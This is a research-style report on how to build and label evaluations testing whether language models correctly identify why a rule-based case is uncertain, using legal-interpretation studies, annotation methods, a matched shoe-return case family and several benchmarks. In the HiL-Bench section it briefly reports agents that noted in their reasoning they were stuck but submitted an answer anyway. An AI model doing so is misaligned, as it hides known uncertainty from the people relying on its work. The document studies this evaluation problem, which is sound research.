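A dissenting judge may read the rule as the majority does but think the evidence was insufficient or a party appealed too late. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme discarded opinions under 10,000 characters because short split decisions tend to depend on simple procedural points. Judges can still disagree about facts or procedure in longer opinions. An evaluator can't filter out these cases by area of law, since judges can also disagree about what a procedural rule means. Someone has to read the opinions to find what the judges disagree about.

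Judges may also disagree about how to interpret laws in general. One may follow the wording while another follows the law's purpose, and each may find the text clear by their own method. *Does judicial disagreement imply ambiguity?*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, suggests that a judge should learn from colleagues' votes only if they share the relevant parts of an interpretive framework. For source attribution, a split over method should still count as an interpretive dispute unless the rule's owner has specified a method. The help-desk model can't settle whether to interpret "unused" by its dictionary definition or by the purpose of the returns policy. But the evaluator should record the reason for the split, because an instruction about method would resolve it without changing the rule.

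Judges can rule unanimously even when a text is unclear, because a judge with doubts may join the majority rather than spend time on a dissent that would rarely change the result. Garner points out that courts also have reasons to avoid calling a text ambiguous. In a criminal case, for example, ambiguity may require the court to adopt the reading that favors the defendant. Published reasons can also be misleading. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, describes a longstanding question about whether judges who cite dictionaries are looking for a word's ordinary meaning or justifying an outcome they prefer. A judge's statement that a text is "plain" is therefore weak support for labeling it uncontested.

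When judges split over a rule, their votes show that it was contested, but the court's decision can also settle the dispute, as a ruling from the shoe shop's head office would. To keep the question open, the evaluator can ask about the law as it stood before the decision, or move the disputed wording into a fictional policy that no court has interpreted.

### Separating mistakes from defensible differences

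An evaluator who recruits readers instead of using court votes can control what the readers see and ask them to explain their answers. But some of their disagreements will come from mistakes. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to find such mistakes in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement makes another true, makes it false or leaves it open.

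Four annotators gave each of 500 items one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and reasons for every item, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own reason.

In one item, annotators read that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" and judged whether preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered that the text made this false because it mentions 5 or 6 cents and not $5. On second reading, the same annotator rejected that reason, presumably because a lowest price doesn't rule out a higher one. Two other annotators still accepted the reason. A single round of voting would have recorded this as a difference of opinion.

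| Stage | Different labels, added up over the 500 items | Agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 878 | 0.35 |
| After removing reasons their own authors rejected | 749 | 0.50 |
| After removing reasons most other annotators rejected | 642 | 0.69 |

Annotators identified at least one of their own errors in 188 of the 500 items (37.6%). Real disagreement remained, since the 500 items kept 749 labels and so at least 125 items kept more than one. The error rate in ordinary data is probably lower, because the researchers took the items from a collection selected for disagreement. The last row overstates how much annotators came to agree, because removing the labels that most other annotators reject will almost inevitably raise agreement. It can also remove a sound minority reading. For a test of contested rules, annotators' rejections of their own reasons are the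 better filter.

Even those rejections aren't perfect evidence of error, because an annotator may give up a defensible view after seeing that others disagree. Hiding names reduces social pressure, but annotators can still see how many people gave each answer. An evaluator could show annotators one reason at a time, without the vote totals.

Some readers also consistently favor one side. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same annotations to separate the difficulty of an item from stable differences between annotators. If one member of the shoe shop's staff always favors the customer, their vote for a refund is weak evidence that a particular clause is unclear. The evaluator can detect this only if each reader judges many cases, including some with obvious answers.

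### How the question changes the answer

When readers are asked whether a rule is ambiguous, their answers depend on how they understand the question. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010) surveyed nearly 1,000 law students for *Ambiguity about Ambiguity*. The students' policy preferences strongly influenced their answers when they judged whether a statute was ambiguous in their own minds, but not when they judged whether ordinary readers of English would agree on its meaning.

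*Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (2011), by the same researchers, extended the work to more than 1,500 students. One case concerned a law that adds prison time for anyone who "uses" a firearm in relation to a drug crime. The defendant had offered to trade a gun for cocaine, and the US Supreme Court decided six to three that this was a use of the gun. Students first stated which outcome they preferred as policy, and then which reading of the text was best. Their preferences affected their readings whether the question was about ordinary meaning or the drafters' intent. The effect was smaller when students had to say how ordinary readers would understand the law. Students' predictions of how a court would rule also followed their preferences.

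Asking students for their preferences first may have strengthened the connection, and most of them had only just started law school. Still, the results are a good reason to ask readers both how they would apply the rule and how they think other competent readers would divide. Answers to the second question can reveal a dispute that a small panel missed. Asking staff what head office would decide is riskier, because it asks them to predict an authority's decision, and such predictions were just as open to wishful thinking in the survey. DRIP-R's annotators answered yet another question, listing outcomes that a shop might plausibly choose.

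Readers also need practice, but practice can remove the disagreement that the evaluator wants to find. For *Modeling Legal Reasoning*, Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues (2023) had four senior law students classify passages from US Supreme Court opinions by their style of reasoning. The team measured agreement every week, discussed difficult passages and revised the instructions. Agreement improved after the team added a chart of guiding questions, and ended at 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The students marked 101 of the 2,748 passages "low confidence". The team then discussed each of these and settled its label by majority vote.

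Group discussion and a majority vote work when a classification has an intended answer, but for contested rules they would erase the disagreement that the gold label is based on. Readers should practice on separate cases, and the evaluator should correct misunderstandings of the task without telling them how to read the disputed word.

### Panels of models as a substitute

Language models can judge thousands of cases cheaply, so some researchers use them in place of human interpreters. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) took 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Five open models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, judged whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with each rule. They applied all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations, and the five rules with the most disagreement to 5,000.

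For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85% of conversations. One required a reply to "clearly recognize" a right to universal equality and fair treatment, and the other required it to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

These figures are less dramatic than they sound, because one dissenting model out of five is enough to break a consensus. If each model independently departed from a shared answer 13% of the time, the panel would lack consensus in half of the conversations. If each model chose between two answers by tossing a coin, the panel would lack consensus in 94% of them. A rate above 85% could therefore mean that the models were answering almost at random, and random answers would not show that people find the rule debatable.

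Rewording the rules probably added disagreement. Anthropic's original rules were for choosing which of two replies better serves a value, such as freedom or equality, but He and colleagues turned them into requirements that a single reply must meet. If a reply must clearly recognize universal equality, a model has to guess whether a pasta recipe violates the rule.

Telling the models how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly or broadly, often reduced disagreement. Without such an instruction, disagreement was highest or close to highest for all five rules tested. Part of the disagreement may therefore have been about interpretive method, although the instruction that reduced disagreement most varied from rule to rule.

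In another experiment, which did not use the panel of five models, the researchers used AI to rewrite five rules. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged each conversation under 12 interpretive instructions, and the researchers measured how much its verdicts varied. The table shows the average entropy of its verdicts over 5,000 conversations, where 0 means all 12 verdicts were the same.

| Original requirement | Rewritten requirement | Before | After |
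|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation, property and other rights | Don't infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
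| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the first three rewrites replace a duty to do something with a ban, so a pasta recipe now clearly complies. That would remove much of the variation without settling any hard question about what counts as cruelty or an invasion of privacy. The last two rewrites are no more precise than the originals. People could easily disagree about which actions reduce global risks, yet the model's verdicts became almost uniform. Agreement between a model's verdicts is therefore weak evidence that a rule is clear to people.

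### Letting a judge model answer "unsure"

In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked six judge models whether chatbot conversations violated 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification for its models. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". Each model judged 500 conversations, both with one rule at a time and with all 57 together.

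Breaking any one rule counts as breaking the set, so a model's verdict on the whole set should match its verdicts on the individual rules, combined with "or" as in Erwin and colleagues' three-valued logic. For example, a model that finds no rule broken but is unsure about one should be unsure about the whole set. Models failed this check in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the set had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57.

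The models nearly always became more lenient when they judged a rule alongside others instead of alone. Depending on the model, 65% to 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates in the two settings. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it judged that rule alone, but found no violation when it judged the full set.

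Some of these changes may be reasonable, because lawyers also read a provision in light of the text around it. For labeling, every reader and model should see the same surrounding rules. Otherwise, a difference in what they saw can look like a difference in interpretation.

The "unsure" option doesn't identify contested rules either because, like a generic "I don't know", it leaves out the reason for the doubt.

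### Why a panel can miss human disputes

Models can share a mistake or a habit of interpretation. On the 500 split appeals, pairs of models agreed with each other 70% to 79% of the time, but none agreed with the court more than 54% of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that similar training may explain this, or that the summaries may have favored one side. In either case, a panel of models could agree on a question that divided experienced judges, and the evaluator would wrongly label it as settled.

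A model on the panel may also make a mistake, such as misreading an exception, and split the panel on a rule that no competent person disputes. Adding models makes such a split more likely if the evaluator requires unanimity, and a majority vote won't correct a mistake that most of the models share. Labels from a panel also favor tested models that resemble its members, because those models tend to find the same rules difficult.

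A panel of models is still useful for finding cases that may be contested. An evaluator can run several models on a large set of cases and send human readers the ones on which the models disagree. The evaluator should also send the same readers a random sample of the cases on which the models agree, to estimate how many disputes the search misses.

### A minimum labeling procedure

The following steps are enough for a small test set:

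1. **Recruit qualified readers.** For a statute, these are lawyers who work with it. For the shoe shop's policy, they are experienced staff from different branches. Seven is a reasonable number, since seven readers will all agree only 8% of the time if 30% of qualified people hold the minority view. For five readers, the figure is 17%.
2. **Give them every relevant fact and the complete rule.** Include definitions, exceptions and past rulings, and tell readers that nothing else exists. Let them report a missing fact or text instead of voting.
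3. **Collect votes independently.** Readers shouldn't see each other's answers or learn that anyone expects a dispute. Each gives an answer, a level of confidence and an estimate of how other competent readers would divide.
4. **Require written reasons.** Each reader quotes the words that decided the matter and explains how they apply.
5. **Have readers review the reasons later.** After about a month, they judge all the reasons without names or vote totals, and may withdraw their own.
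6. **Check that the remaining reasons concern meaning.** Someone who didn't vote identifies the exact point of disagreement. A second person does the same independently.

Suppose seven members of staff consider the shoes worn for one evening on the carpet, and four would grant the refund while three would refuse it. The same vote can lead to different labels:

| Why the three refused | Label |
|---|---|
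| They think any wear counts as use, while the others think only outdoor wear does | Contested |
| They assumed that the shoes had also been outside | Missing case fact, if the description leaves this open |
| They remembered a written time limit that the evaluator had left out | Missing rule knowledge |
| They miscounted the days since delivery and withdrew their answers | Settled, if nobody else objects |

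A sensible threshold for "contested" is at least two readers on each side whose reasons hold up under the review. This excludes lone dissents, which may reflect one person's habits. For "settled", all the readers should agree and few should expect others to disagree. The evaluator can leave cases that meet neither threshold out of the main test. With seven readers and a true 70–30 split, the threshold for "contested" would still miss a third of contested cases, but reliable labels matter more in a test set than including every disputed case.

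## Building matched cases and labelling their causes

Expert votes can show that staff disagree about whether a pair of shoes is "unused". To test whether a model detects this disagreement, rather than attributing uncertainty to the wording of every returns policy, an evaluator needs a matched item family. The family includes other versions of the case, with the same customer and shoes, in which the model lacks a fact, lacks a rule, or has everything it needs.

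Matched items have a longer history in language research. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small edits to items from ten datasets, usually to change the correct answer. For example, changing "two" to "three" makes a caption false if it describes two dogs face to face in an image. Models did much worse on the edited items, although the edits weren't designed to trick them. The researchers recommend writing the edits without looking at a model's answers, so that the set isn't tailored to that model's weaknesses. They also warn that although such a set can expose a failure, good results don't confirm mastery, because nobody can write every nearby case.

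*PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing benchmark for rules. Models read synthetic incident reports and decide whether Minnesota's rules require a hospital to report the event. Of the 5,074 cases, 3,455 are complete, 1,362 lack a decisive fact that the model can ask for, and 257 have all the facts but fall into a gap or contradiction in the policy. GPT-5 reached the right verdict in 97.0% of the complete cases and 88.7% of those with a missing fact, but in only 7.8% of those with a policy gap or contradiction. It declared most of the events in that last group reportable.

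Two features limit what PSEBench can show about source attribution. The model always has the policy, so no case tests missing rule knowledge. The policy-gap cases also come from separate templates instead of edits to the complete cases, and they differ in other ways, including length. They average 281 words, against 170 for complete cases and 109 for cases with a missing fact. A program that called every report over 267 words "uncertain" would catch more than half of the policy-gap cases and wrongly flag about 5% of the complete cases. Its F1 would be at least 0.46, higher than the scores of 11 of the 15 models tested. Nothing suggests that the models relied on length, but a model trained on such cases could.

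The design below combines these ideas with the methods for deleting facts, withholding rules and collecting votes. This combination is not an existing benchmark, so no model has a score on it.

### The shoe-return family

Every version contains the clause "We refund unused shoes returned within 30 days of delivery" and the same customer message, written on 20 June: "I've worn these shoes only once, for an hour on my living-room carpet. I'm returning them today. Can I have a refund?" The model can't see the shop's order records.

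Two things vary. The message either adds "They arrived on 2 June" or, to keep the length similar, "I paid for them by card". And the shop's definition of "unused" is either in the prompt, in a staff handbook that the model hasn't seen, or nonexistent. Where there is a definition, it reads: "Shoes are unused if the customer has worn them only indoors and for no more than two hours." This gives six versions:

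| Version | Delivery date | Definition | Correct diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | Given | In the prompt | No uncertainty: the refund is due | None |
| Date missing | Not given | In the prompt | Missing case fact | Ask the customer for the date |
| Handbook withheld | Given | In the unseen handbook | Missing rule knowledge | Look up the definition |
| Meaning disputed | Given | Doesn't exist | Interpretive dispute | Refer the question to head office |
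| Date missing, handbook withheld | Not given | In the unseen handbook | Missing case fact and missing rule knowledge | Ask for the date and look up the definition |
| Date missing, meaning disputed | Not given | Doesn't exist | Missing case fact and interpretive dispute | Ask for the date, then refer if the answer still matters |

Without the words "only once", a careful reader could ask whether the customer had also worn the shoes outside, and every version would lack a second fact. The dispute label also requires that qualified staff have disagreed about these exact shoes.

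In the combined versions, the answer to one question can make the other irrelevant. If the shoes arrived on 2 May, the customer is too late whatever "unused" means, and head office has nothing to decide. A model that refers the dispute to head office before asking for the date has identified a real cause but may waste someone's time. The order matters less when the second step is only checking a handbook.

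Some families should end in a refusal, so that "grant the refund" isn't always the settled answer. If the limit is two hours, changing one hour to three is enough. The evaluator should also record every edit, as Huang and colleagues did for AM-Bench in notes kept outside the agent's workspace. Their instructions called for comparing the tool names, tool descriptions and error messages in each version, as well as the request. A tool called "check two-hour limit" would reveal the limit even if the handbook were hidden.

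### A hidden definition or no definition?

If the evaluator only deletes the definition, the "handbook withheld" and "meaning disputed" prompts become identical. Even a good model that gives the same answer to both must then get one wrong.

Existing benchmarks contain collisions of this kind. In PolicyGuardBench, a model judges whether an agent's actions violated a policy. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* found 60 groups of items in one of the benchmark's test sets that looked identical to the model but had conflicting labels. Any model that gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 labels in that set. That is a tiny share of its 11,545 items, but in a carelessly built shoe family every such pair would have this problem. The paper also found two items in ShARC's development set that are distinguished only by an annotation the model never sees, although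 the expected response to one is "No" and to the other is a follow-up question.

The prompt therefore has to contain evidence of whether a definition exists. There are several ways to supply it:

| Evidence | Handbook withheld | Meaning disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Table of contents | Lists a page of definitions that the prompt doesn't include | Lists only pages that the prompt includes |
| Statement about the rules | "The staff handbook defines the terms in this policy" | "These are all the shop's written rules on returns" |
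| Search tool | Finds the definition | Searches every document and finds none |

If only disputed cases say that the rules are complete, a model can learn to answer "dispute" whenever it reads that sentence, so the settled and date-missing versions should say it too. Some disputed versions should also mention a handbook and show the model its definitions page, which defines only "delivery". Then the model has to check whether the missing text would help, not just whether the shop has a handbook.

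Real prompts often contain no evidence either way, and an evaluator may want a version like that. The correct diagnosis then depends on whether the shop has defined "unused" somewhere, so the model should check, and refer the question if it finds nothing. Confidently diagnosing a dispute would go beyond the evidence, even if the shop turns out to have no definition.

### When a search finds nothing

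When the model has a search tool, the correct diagnosis can change partway through a case. Searching for a definition is a sensible first step in both the withheld and the disputed version. If the search finds one, the case is settled. If it finds nothing, a dispute becomes more likely, by an amount that depends on the tool.

Let p be the probability, before the search, that a definition exists, and r the probability that the search would find an existing definition. After a fruitless search, the probability that one exists is:

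p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a definition exists. If a tool that finds 95% of existing definitions returns nothing, that probability falls to about 5%, and it is reasonable for the model to refer the question. If the tool succeeds only 14% of the time, as Zheng and colleagues' bar-exam search did, the probability falls only to 46%, and the model should search again or ask a colleague for the handbook. An evaluator who wants a failed search to clearly change the diagnosis should use a reliable tool and tell the model that the tool covers every document.

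Searches and questions can also fail in less obvious ways. *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026), which tests agents on business-planning problems, pairs each insufficient description with six kinds of feedback: complete, partial, uncertain, wrongly retrieved, conflicting and unavailable. The intended problem stays the same, so differences in the result come from the feedback. A shoe family could use several of these:

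- The search returns the definition of "unused" for electrical goods. The model still lacks the rule and should keep looking.
- The search returns two undated editions of the handbook with different limits. The model needs to find out which is in force, and should refer the question if both are.
- The customer doesn't remember the delivery date. The cause is still a missing case fact, but the remedy is now to ask the courier.
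- The handbook says that unused shoes are those worn "only briefly" indoors. The search has succeeded, and it may have uncovered a dispute.

The evaluator should write these replies in advance and relabel the case after each one. A single label for the whole conversation would penalize a model that correctly said "I need the handbook" before the search and "head office has to decide" after it.

### What to record for each item

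The "clause card" used in PSEBench is a good starting point for the record. Han and colleagues generate each report from a card that lists the conditions that decide the verdict, the facts that establish each condition, the correct verdict and the policy passages it is based on. For versions with a missing fact, the card also lists the withheld facts and the reasons the remaining ones fit more than one verdict. A language model drafts the cards and people correct them.

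Testing source attribution requires some further fields. The table fills them in for the version with no date and no definition, using invented votes:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decisive facts | Delivery date: unknown. Outdoor wear: none. Indoor wear: one hour |
| Governing text | The refund clause. No definition of "unused" exists |
| What the model was shown | The exact prompt, the tool descriptions and every tool result |
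| Acceptable outcomes | No decision until the date is known; a refusal if it is more than 30 days ago; otherwise a referral |
| Expert votes and reasons | With the date set to 2 June, four would grant the refund because only outdoor wear is use, and three would refuse because any wear is |
| Causes | Missing case fact; interpretive dispute |
| Remedy | Ask for the date, then refer if the shoes arrived in time |
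| Who can supply it | The customer for the date; head office for the meaning |

A program can help identify the decisive facts, as *Unknown is not normal* (2026) shows for clinical risk scores. A language model reads a doctor's note and records each fact as present, explicitly absent or unknown, with a supporting quotation. The program then calculates which scores are still possible and asks only about unknowns that could move the patient into a different risk category. The distinction between absent and unknown also matters for the shoes. "Only once, on my living-room carpet" rules out outdoor wear, but a message that doesn't mention the outdoors leaves that possibility open.

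Some of these labels depend only on the case, so they are the same for every model. No model has information about when an invented customer's shoes arrived, and staff disagree about the carpet whichever model is answering. The label for missing rule knowledge is also the same for every model when the handbook is fictional, but with a real law it depends on what the model retained from training. The label for capability failure always depends on the model, as do the repair-based labels of Liu and colleagues.

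*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used trials with particular models to set labels that apply to all models. It removed details from well-specified tasks and ran agents on the results. A missing detail was labelled "outcome-critical" if every trial failed without it, "divergent" if results varied, and "benign" if agents reliably worked it out. A separate check removed variants that had accidentally become new, valid tasks. For example, deleting the age range from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves a request that still makes sense.

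These labels describe real consequences rather than a reader's guess about importance. But an agent that guesses the missing detail one time in five will fail three trials in a row 51% of the time. Pu and colleagues released 100 variants of software-repair tasks, 31 of them labelled outcome-critical. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 79 of the 100 in at least one of three attempts, without being able to ask anyone. Even if those 79 included all 69 of the other tasks, at least 10 were tasks that supposedly couldn't be done without the missing information. The model may have guessed the details or found them in the code.

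An evaluator should therefore store the case labels with the item and keep a separate record for each model. That record should include whether the model can solve the settled version and, for real rules, whether it answers correctly without the text. If a model gets the settled shoe case wrong when given all the relevant information, its mistakes on the other versions may not come from misdiagnosing the source of uncertainty.

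### Testing a label by applying each remedy

A correct label predicts which remedy will work. The evaluator can test this by applying each remedy separately to a fresh copy of each version and having people who know the policy judge whether the case now has one answer.

| Version | Supply the date | Search the handbook | Reason for longer | Obtain a ruling on "unused" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date missing | Settles it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
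| Handbook withheld | No effect | Settles it | No effect | Settles it |
| Meaning disputed | No effect | No effect | No effect | Settles it |

Ideally, only the right remedy would settle each version, but a ruling from head office also settles a version whose answer was already in the handbook. To establish a dispute, the evaluator therefore first has to show that qualified readers still disagree when given every existing document. The combined versions need two remedies, so the evaluator should use a delivery date within the 30 days and check that neither remedy is enough alone.

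The tested model's confidence is a poor substitute for the readers' judgment, because a customer's reply of "Of course they're unused" may remove the model's doubt without resolving the question.

A correct answer can also come from a guess. GPT-OSS-120B asked no questions in 77.1% of PSEBench's missing-fact cases but reached the right verdict in 67.9%, so it was right without asking anything in at least 45%. Supplying the fact with two different values gives a stronger check. A model that uses the delivery date should grant the refund for 2 June and refuse it for 2 May, while one that makes the same guess for both dates will get one wrong.

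The most misleading result comes from imposing a definition. Suppose the evaluator adds the two-hour rule to the "meaning disputed" version. Everyone now agrees that the refund is due, which shows that the undefined word caused the disagreement. It doesn't show that the staff who would have refused were wrong, or that a model was wrong to report a dispute. A definition that excluded all wear would have led everyone to agree that no refund was due. Trying both definitions shows the problem, because each produces agreement and nothing in the original policy favours either. In the version where the handbook is merely hidden, by contrast, only one of the definitions is the shop's actual rule.

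*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* similarly distinguishes restoring a rule from adding one. A tax item in LegalBench leaves out the table of rates needed to answer it, and restoring the table lets a model answer the original question from the supplied law. In a task about airline baggage fees, the rules allow more than one way to allocate the bags. Telling the model to choose the cheapest allocation amends the task, because it adds a preference that the rules did not contain. The definite rules that *DRIP-R* added to Amazon's returns policy were amendments too. Both kinds of change alter the prompt, so the models have to answer again.

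Expert review is another useful check, though it may not show that experts disagree either. Two patient-safety experts reviewed 90 PSEBench cases together and agreed with the intended label on 28 of 30 complete cases, 29 of 30 cases with a missing fact and all 30 cases with a policy gap. Their agreement is good evidence that the cases are sensible, but it doesn't replace independent votes.

### Using text and purpose to create a dispute

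Besides removing a definition, one can make a case contestable by keeping the rule the same and changing the facts so that the rule's wording and purpose support different verdicts, as in Fuller's example of the military truck in the park. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) used cases of this kind to compare people with models in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*. One rule bans dogs from a restaurant to prevent noisy interruptions. A noisy dog violates both the wording and the purpose, a well-behaved service dog only the wording, a squawking parrot only the purpose, and a customer without an animal neither.

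The same four combinations work for the shoes if the policy adds that the shop accepts only unused shoes "so that we can sell them again as new":

| | Shop could sell them as new | Shop could not sell them as new |
|---|---|---|
| Never worn | Still sealed in the box: clearly a refund | Never worn, but a dog has chewed one heel: possibly contested |
| Worn | Worn for an hour on carpet, no marks: possibly contested | Worn outdoors for three weeks: clearly no refund |

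The clear cases and the possibly contested ones share a rule, a customer and most of their wording, and no documents are missing from any of them. As long as the prompt states that the policy is complete, it doesn't need to indicate whether a definition is hidden.

The experiment used four rules, about dogs, vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. Each rule had all four combinations, both in previously published wording and in new wording that the models couldn't have seen in training. Each of the 115 participants saw one set and rated on a seven-point scale whether the person had broken the rule. Llama 3.2 90B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o did the same. Text and purpose both affected people's ratings and every model's, in the new cases as well as the old. This makes it unlikely that the models were only repeating published answers.

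A conflict between a rule's text and its purpose may not produce a dispute. An average rating near the middle could mean that people split or that most of them were unsure. People may also agree to follow the text, since breaking it raised their ratings by about three points, and a case where nearly everyone does so is settled. Each candidate case therefore needs experts to vote and give their reasons. Nunes and colleagues asked only whether someone had broken the rule, so their results can't show whether a model would recognize the conflict as the source of its doubt.

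Their experiment also shows that carefully matched cases can still produce different judgments. The researchers designed the new cases to be equivalent to the old ones and predicted that people would give text and purpose the same weight in both. Instead, the effect of breaking the text fell from 3.08 points in the old cases to 2.78 in the new ones. All four models shifted in the same direction, and the researchers couldn't identify which difference in wording was responsible. An evaluator who rewrites a shoe case for a new family should collect new votes for it, even if the rewrite seems trivial.

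Voting conditions also matter. In an earlier experiment that Nunes and colleagues describe, people who had to wait 15 seconds before answering relied more on the text than people who had to answer within four seconds. If one branch's staff vote between customers and another's vote at a quiet desk, some of the split may come from how much time they had.

A language model can help find candidate cases. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) gives a model two versions of a policy and asks for three short, realistic scenarios that comply with one and violate the other. An evaluator could supply two defensible readings of "unused", such as "never worn" and "never worn outdoors", and get cases such as shoes worn on a treadmill, at an indoor wedding or up and down the stairs of an apartment building. Staff can then vote on each case under the shop's original wording. Cases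 they agree on can serve as settled controls, and cases they disagree on because they interpret the wording differently can start new families.

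## Obtaining the model's diagnosis

For each version in a matched family, the evaluator has to find out what the model identifies as the cause of the uncertainty. The most direct way is to ask the model. The evaluator can also observe which remedy it chooses, or infer its diagnosis from its confidence and from how its answers vary between runs. These methods can give different results for the same case. In the "meaning disputed" version, for example, a model may grant the refund in all ten runs but still reply, when asked, that the shop never defined "unused".

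| Method | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the cause | Any cause, including a dispute | The question can suggest a doubt, and the reply may not match what the model does |
| Watch the remedy | What the model does in practice | One action can fit several causes |
| Infer from confidence or repeated answers | Instability that the model doesn't mention | A model that always picks the same reading looks certain |

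### Asking for the cause

A model can pick the cause of the uncertainty from a list or describe it in its own words. A list makes scoring easy, but it can suggest causes the model might not have produced unprompted. A written answer avoids this problem but is often vague. For example, "The policy is unclear" could mean that the handbook was withheld or that the policy is in dispute. Asking "Who or what could settle this?" usually separates the two, because the handbook would settle the first and head office would settle the second.

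Listing the possible causes of uncertainty in a prompt may itself produce doubt. A reader who is asked whether a fact is missing, a rule is missing or people disagree about the rule will reasonably suppose that something is wrong, and a model that looks for a problem will probably find one. In the Colorado study, for example, GPT 5.2 got fewer complete cases right when instructed to check for gaps. Ren and colleagues saw no such effect when they compared their prompt with a generic one, but both prompts told the model that it might be uncertain.

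The settled versions show how large this effect is. Suppose a model decides 95 of 100 settled cases when it answers freely, but only 80 when the prompt lists the causes. The list then created doubt in at least 15 cases. Adding an option such as "nothing is missing" should reduce the effect, though the question still implies that there is a problem.

### Watching whether an agent asks for help

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues tested whether coding agents ask for help when they need it. Annotators put three to five gaps in each of 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks. Some gaps are missing values, such as the cutoff time in a task to count "quick pit stops". Others are vague requests, such as one about "countries in the Middle East", or contradictory instructions.

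Agents could question a simulated human, played by a language model that had a list of the gaps. If a question targeted a gap, the simulated human supplied the missing information. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant question". The table gives the results for the database tasks. A task counts as completed if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Completed with all information | Completed when it could ask | Gaps resolved by asking | Questions that targeted a gap |
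|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

The agents did even worse on the software tasks, where the best completed 9.4% and none resolved more than 36.2% of the gaps. They could do most of the tasks when they had the missing information, so they failed mainly because they didn't ask for it.

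Many gaps become apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. An evaluator may therefore underrate a model by asking for a diagnosis before it has explored the task environment.

An agent that notices a problem doesn't always ask about it. An AI judge sorted more than 3,600 failed runs by type. In some of the failures it classed under "alignment" for Claude Opus 4.6 on the database tasks, the agent acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. These runs made up 45% of the alignment failures when the agent had nobody to ask, and about 40% when it could ask. A test based only on actions would count them as failures to notice the problem.

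### Why a question is not yet a diagnosis

HiL-Bench gives an agent the same credit for any relevant question, whatever kind of gap it addresses, so the agent never has to identify the cause. The agent doesn't have to choose a remedy either, because the same simulated human can fill every gap. The annotators also rejected any gap that lacked a single clear resolution, which rules out disputes over interpretation.

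In the shoe shop example, the model's choice of whom to ask is a large part of its diagnosis. It could sensibly ask head office, "Does an hour on the carpet count as use?", or search the handbook if the shop has one, but asking the customer would be a mistake. Even a question to the right person may come from habit. A model that always asks customers for the delivery date will appear to identify the problem in every version where the date is missing.

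Training on questions has the same weakness. Elfeki and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for questions that targeted a gap, penalized it for other questions and added a reward for covering more of the gaps. On 30 new database tasks, its completion rate rose from 4% to 21%, and its F1 for asking, which combines the last two columns of the table, rose from 18% to 46%. Training on one type of task also helped with the other, and the researchers conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone. It may instead have learned that these tasks always have gaps, since each contains at least three. Tasks with no gaps would help distinguish these explanations.

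### CAR-bench: when asking is the wrong remedy

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) comes closer to scoring the choice of remedy. It tests a voice assistant in a car, with 58 software tools, 19 policies and a simulated driver. In 50 tasks, the driver's request is ambiguous, such as asking to go to Paris when there are several routes. Sometimes the assistant should ask which route the driver wants. In other tasks, the driver has a stored preference for the fastest route, and asking counts as a failure because the assistant could have looked this up.

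In another 90 tasks, the researchers removed a tool, one of its settings or part of the data it returns. This makes the driver's request impossible, and the assistant has to say so. Each model attempted every task three times.

| Model | Ordinary tasks: at least once | All three times | Missing tool or information: at least once | All three times | Ambiguous request: at least once | All three times |
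|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 80% | 71% | 48% | 68% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 66% | 82% | 60% | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 57% | 45% | 31% | 46% | 22% |

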